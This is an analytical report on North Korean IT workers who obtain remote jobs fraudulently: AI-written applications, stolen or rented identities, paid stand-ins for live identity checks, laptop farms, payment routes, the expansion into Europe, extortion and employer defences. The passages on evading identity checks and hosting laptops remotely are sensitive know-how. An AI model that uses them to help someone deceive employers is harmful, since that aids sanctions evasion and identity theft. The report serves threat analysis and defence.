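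*North Korean IT Workers Use AI for Fraudulent Remote Employment* (2026), an August entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, links AI to successful job applications more directly than the other evidence does. It describes workers who used ChatGPT for interview answers and AI to alter their faces, and who got jobs at US and British companies. Authorities arrested or charged 39 people. However, an AI system wrote the summary, and it doesn't establish that the workers would have failed without these tools. It also covers only people who were hired, so it would leave out any applicants who used the same tools and were rejected.

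Some cells use people to handle job interviews. In September 2026, *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) described three weeks of observing a new recruit called Jasmine inside a North Korean cell. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. The cell had picked her for her spoken English and trained her to attend interviews and client meetings as a "caller" while other operatives did the technical work. Within days she was meeting a client's chief executive. A chatbot can write a convincing cover letter in seconds, but the cell would have had less need of Jasmine if AI could also reliably handle a live interview.

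## How the IT worker operation runs and how it spread beyond the United States

A good cover letter gets a North Korean IT worker as far as an interview. To collect a salary, the worker must also pass an identity check, receive a company laptop, use it from another country without anyone noticing, and have the pay sent to an account the employer will accept. Most of these steps are much easier with help from someone who lives where the worker claims to live.

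### From persona to pay

The North Korean (DPRK) workers belong to teams, and each team has a manager who is responsible for its earnings and makes sure that the workers have identity documents and payment accounts. *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a study by the 11-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, reports a quota of $10,000 or more per worker per month, although one manager in Russia set goals as low as $3,500.

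A team can build a persona from invented and stolen details, or it can buy or rent an account whose owner has already passed a website's checks. A rented social media account may have years of genuine history. The team then uses other personas as references. This step can fail if the employer finds a former manager's contact details independently, or if a website notices the same identity document on two accounts.

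A forged document may be enough if the employer only looks at a scan. If a check is done live, the team can pay a stand-in. The FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026) lists Americans who appear on camera, attend interviews, and give fingerprints or take urine tests for the workers. The identity check may then work as designed, because a real American has turned up, but someone else will do the job.

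Next, the employer mails a laptop to the address on file. A facilitator there plugs it in and keeps it online, and the worker controls it from abroad with remote-desktop software or a small device that relays the screen and keyboard, so the employer sees a connection from an American home. According to Information Age's *Fake IT workers funnel millions to North Korea*, facilitators typically get a monthly fee. A home that hosts several of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

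Laptop farms are easy to disrupt because one raid can end every job at an address. The FBI says the teams have responded by running more farms with fewer laptops in each. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents seized 187 laptops and other devices when they raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026. That is fewer than five per home on average, which fits the FBI's description.

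The FBI says that North Korean IT workers increasingly hire freelancers, usually in or near Pakistan, India and Nigeria, to do their jobs for a fraction of the salary. An employer's contract could then be in an American's name while a Nigerian programmer writes the code, and neither of them would know about the North Korean team in between.

Wages often go to a third party, who keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The workers also use money-transfer services such as PayPal, Payoneer and Wise, or ask for cryptocurrency. The sanctions team reported that payment companies had delayed or blocked workers' wages over the previous year by closing accounts, and it thought the workers were probably moving towards cryptocurrency as a result. A mismatch between the employee's name and the name on the bank account can also expose the worker. The real owner of a stolen identity may also receive a tax form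 for a job they never held, which the FBI described as a warning sign in May 2024.

The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85–90% of the workers' income. The sanctions team says workers must give half their income to the organisation they work for and then pay further cuts to the government, superiors and partners, which can leave them with as little as 5–10%. The two accounts roughly agree if the FBI counts those organisations as part of the government, which would be reasonable because they include the bodies in charge of munitions and atomic energy.

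### What Mandiant reported in September 2024

Google's Mandiant unit had described much of this in *Staying a Step Ahead*, published on 23 September 2024. Mandiant tracked the workers as UNC5267, which HR Dive describes as a "non-centralized" group. That is consistent with the sanctions team's later finding that many ministries and party bodies run their own teams.

According to Mandiant figures cited in Steptoe's *North Korean IT Worker Infiltration Threats Expose Risks for Organizational Cyber Resilience*, a single American facilitator compromised more than 60 Americans' identities, and the resulting jobs affected over 300 companies and brought in at least $6.8 million between 2020 and 2023. Information Age adds that 35 Americans ended up with false tax liabilities.

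The $6.8 million averages less than $23,000 per company over three years, so many of the jobs must have been short, part-time or badly paid. A newer case is similar. Greig reports that prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026, or roughly $43,000 per company. If a typical job brings in so little, a team has to keep finding new ones, which gives it good reason to use a chatbot to write cover letters.

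According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant had seen no direct espionage or destructive activity by the workers at that point, but it warned that many had enough access to change code or administer networks.

### The spread to Europe

GTIG's *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025) reported that by April 2025 there were more operations in Europe, more extortion, and workers using personal computers to operate inside employers' virtual machines. The evidence is most detailed for Europe.

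In late 2024, one worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and applied to several European organisations, especially in defence and government. The worker made up references, built a rapport with recruiters and had some personas vouch for others. GTIG wrote that the worker sought these jobs but did not say that any were offered. Mandiant told the sanctions team about what appears to be the same case, saying that workers used 12 personas and recruitment agencies "to gain employment" at defence subcontractors. That phrase could mean that they got the jobs or only that they tried to.

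GTIG has better evidence of completed work in the United Kingdom, where projects included websites, bots, blockchain software and an AI web application. Workers in Europe found clients through Upwork, Freelancer and Telegram, and claimed to come from countries including Italy, Japan, Ukraine and Vietnam. They took payment in cryptocurrency or through Payoneer and TransferWise (now Wise).

The workers' helpers had also spread beyond the United States. One worker used facilitators in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and a company laptop supposedly meant for New York was running in London. The employer was probably American, so this case is better evidence of a support network in Europe than of European victims.

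GTIG also examined the infrastructure of a suspected facilitator. It found résumés for invented people with degrees from Belgrade University and addresses in Slovakia, instructions for using European job sites, and contact details for a broker of false passports. One document explained how to look for work in Serbia and advised using the Serbian time zone in messages.

Other sources describe cases involving Serbian companies. The sanctions team describes workers in China who used a US-registered front company to win contracts with a Serbian firm. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, written by two South Korean researchers for the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a worker who got into a Serbian cryptocurrency business and stole about $175,000.

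This evidence shows that North Koreans were working and looking for work in Europe, but it is harder to say how much had changed, because GTIG's map of affected countries gives no yearly counts. A US government advisory quoted by Security Magazine in 2022 had already listed Europe among the places where the workers found clients. The sanctions report repeats the findings on Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, but it got them from Mandiant, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

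GTIG thinks the operation probably spread beyond the United States because publicity, indictments and right-to-work checks had made it harder to get and keep a job there. This fits the timing of US enforcement. CSIS dates a US programme against laptop farms to March 2024, and Steptoe mentions the arrest of an alleged facilitator in Nashville that August, a few months before the 12-persona case.

But Europe may have been attractive anyway. CSIS cites looser oversight there, plenty of remote work and less awareness of the threat. Investigators may also have found more cases because they had started looking. A fall in American cases would help show which explanation is right, but GTIG gave no figures showing a fall and still called the United States a key target.

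The workers continued to operate in the United States. In August, Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that an unnamed federal agency had hired one. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced action against schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. US enforcement probably pushed some workers towards Europe, but the smaller laptop farms and wider use of paid helpers suggest that many adapted their methods and kept targeting US employers.

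### Extortion by dismissed workers

GTIG also found that IT workers had made more extortion attempts since late October 2024, and against larger organisations. Recently dismissed workers threatened to publish their former employers' data, including source code, or give it to a competitor. GTIG based this finding on "multiple sources" but did not say how many attempts it had counted or whether anyone paid.

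The FBI independently supports the general point. *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) warned that the FBI had seen such extortion in recent months. But the tactic was older. In October 2023, the FBI had already listed as a warning sign threats to release source code unless the client paid more.

GTIG says some dismissed workers used to offer references for their other personas, hoping the company would rehire them under a new name. That only makes sense if the employer doesn't know who they really are. Workers who suspect the company has found out have little to lose by making threats.

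GTIG suggested that US law enforcement had put pressure on the workers' income and made them more aggressive. A simpler possibility is that companies got better at recognising IT workers and dismissed more of them, which would lead to more extortion even if each worker was no more likely to try it than before. Both explanations could be true, and GTIG's evidence can't distinguish between them.

Workers who turn to extortion usually already have the data they need. The FBI's October 2026 notice says that workers "almost always" take data out of the company, because most have to record their screens to prove to their superiors that they are working. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that North Koreans have also hired people in the United States to intimidate companies and laptop hosts in person.

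### Personal computers and virtual machines

The third finding has the least published evidence. Some employers let staff use their own computers to log in to a virtual machine that simulates a company desktop. GTIG believed that IT workers saw this as an opportunity, and wrote that in January 2025 the workers were operating in such environments. GTIG named no employer and described no case.

If the company never posts a laptop, it has no suspicious delivery address to notice, and the worker doesn't need a facilitator to receive one. The company can still log what happens inside the virtual machine, but it may not see what else is running on the worker's computer, such as a screen recorder.

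Two security companies have seen behaviour that fits this pattern. Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations* describes workers who persistently asked to use a personal computer. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* found that workers had used Google Translate to prepare excuses for using their own devices and bank accounts. Both companies sell protection against such threats, and neither observation shows how common the practice is. The Texas seizures suggest that personal devices have not replaced laptop farms.

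### What connects the study to Gemini

GTIG covers the same scheme in its January 2025 report on Gemini and its April 2025 study, though the April study does not mention Gemini. The Gemini users' cover letters and questions about pay fit the application stage of the operation, but GTIG has not publicly tied any Gemini account to the 12 personas, the Belgrade résumés or the laptop in London.

Mandiant's contribution to the sanctions report describes suspected IT workers who used AI writing tools and applied for software jobs in April and May 2024, including one that required a US security clearance. Mandiant did not name the tools. The European cases help explain what a cover letter from Gemini could lead to, but they are not evidence that Gemini wrote any of the applications.

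### How many workers, and how much money

The most widely quoted figure for the scheme's revenue, nearly $800 million in 2024, comes from the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, which Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* dates to 12 March 2026. The Treasury sanctioned six people and two organisations, including a Vietnamese businessman who, it said, had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans.

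The sanctions team estimates $350–800 million for the same year, which puts the Treasury's number at the top of the range. The two estimates are probably not independent, because the United States belongs to the team. Neither the team nor the Treasury explains how it reached its figure.

The team's revenue range can be roughly checked against its other estimates. It estimated that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers abroad, most of them in China, and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. It put average earnings abroad at about $10,000 a month and thought workers at home might earn about the same. At that rate, the combined 1,450 to 3,200 workers would bring in $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the revenue range. Reaching $800 million would take about 6,700 workers at the same rate, or 3,200 workers each earning nearly $21,000 a month.

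The headcount may be too low. The team calls it conservative, and a UN panel estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 workers were overseas. Each worker could also earn more by subcontracting to freelancers, which lets one North Korean hold more jobs. On the published evidence, hundreds of millions of dollars a year is believable, but $800 million is better read as an upper estimate.

The team also thought that revenue had fallen modestly from 2023 to 2024. If so, the operation may have spread to Europe in late 2024 to make up for lost income, and reaching more countries didn't necessarily make it more profitable.

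### Jobs outside IT

Recent cases include jobs that need no programming. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes five suspected North Korean workers in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine whom the security company Huntress investigated this year. All five cases come from one company's clients, so they can't show how common such hires are.

*North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Tilley, 2025) argues that the threat extends far beyond large American technology companies. Tilley works for Okta, which sells identity checks and gains customers if employers in every industry feel at risk. The companies in the October 2026 prosecution included healthcare and retail businesses, but an employer's industry doesn't show what job a worker held, since hospitals also need programmers.

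The Huntress cases show how the workers gave themselves away. Two employees of the same company submitted photos of Chinese identity cards with the same physical damage, because both had photographed the same card. In the healthcare case, three employees who said they were Chinese often logged in through services that hide a user's location. Their activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time, but that is 8 a.m. in China, so the hour alone is weak evidence that they were North Korean.

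### Defences that don't depend on the application

*Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued on 31 July, still lists clumsy English as a warning sign but adds that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. Employers therefore have to rely more on things a chatbot can't supply, such as a physical presence, a delivery address, a bank account and consistent behaviour over months.

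Identity checks still help, particularly live ones. According to CSIS, a cybersecurity company disclosed an attempted intrusion linked to an IT worker in 2024, then began verifying identities by fingerprint and releasing laptops only to people with photo identification. These measures should stop a worker who has a stolen name and a forged ID scan, but they may not stop one who has paid the name's real owner to cooperate, so checks at hiring aren't enough.

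The FBI recommends several layers of identity checks that continue throughout employment, an approach it calls "identity in depth." An employer might check that the person on a video call is the one who passed the first check, look for remote-control devices on company laptops, and question a change of bank account. To evade all of these checks, a team would have to pay a helper to stay available for the whole job, and that helper might expose the scheme.

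Several weak signs together identify impostors more reliably than one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one employee in 1,000 is an impostor, and that a sign such as odd working hours appears in 80% of impostors and 10% of honest staff. An employer who investigates everyone with that sign will investigate about 100 honest people for each impostor on staff. If the employer waits until someone shows three such signs, and the signs occur independently, it will catch only about half of the impostors, but roughly one in three people it investigates will be an impostor.

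Real signs are less independent than that. An honest employee may work strange hours and connect through a service that hides their location because they are travelling. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate staff, and that filtering out names associated with IT workers can block qualified applicants and hurt victims of identity theft. It recommends treating weak signs as reasons to look more closely, not as proof.

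Employers can also limit the damage from a worker they fail to catch. The sanctions team advises them not to give remote IT workers access to proprietary information. That isn't practical for every job, since a programmer has to see some code, but a new hire rarely needs all of it. Restricting access limits what a worker can copy and, if dismissed, threaten to publish.
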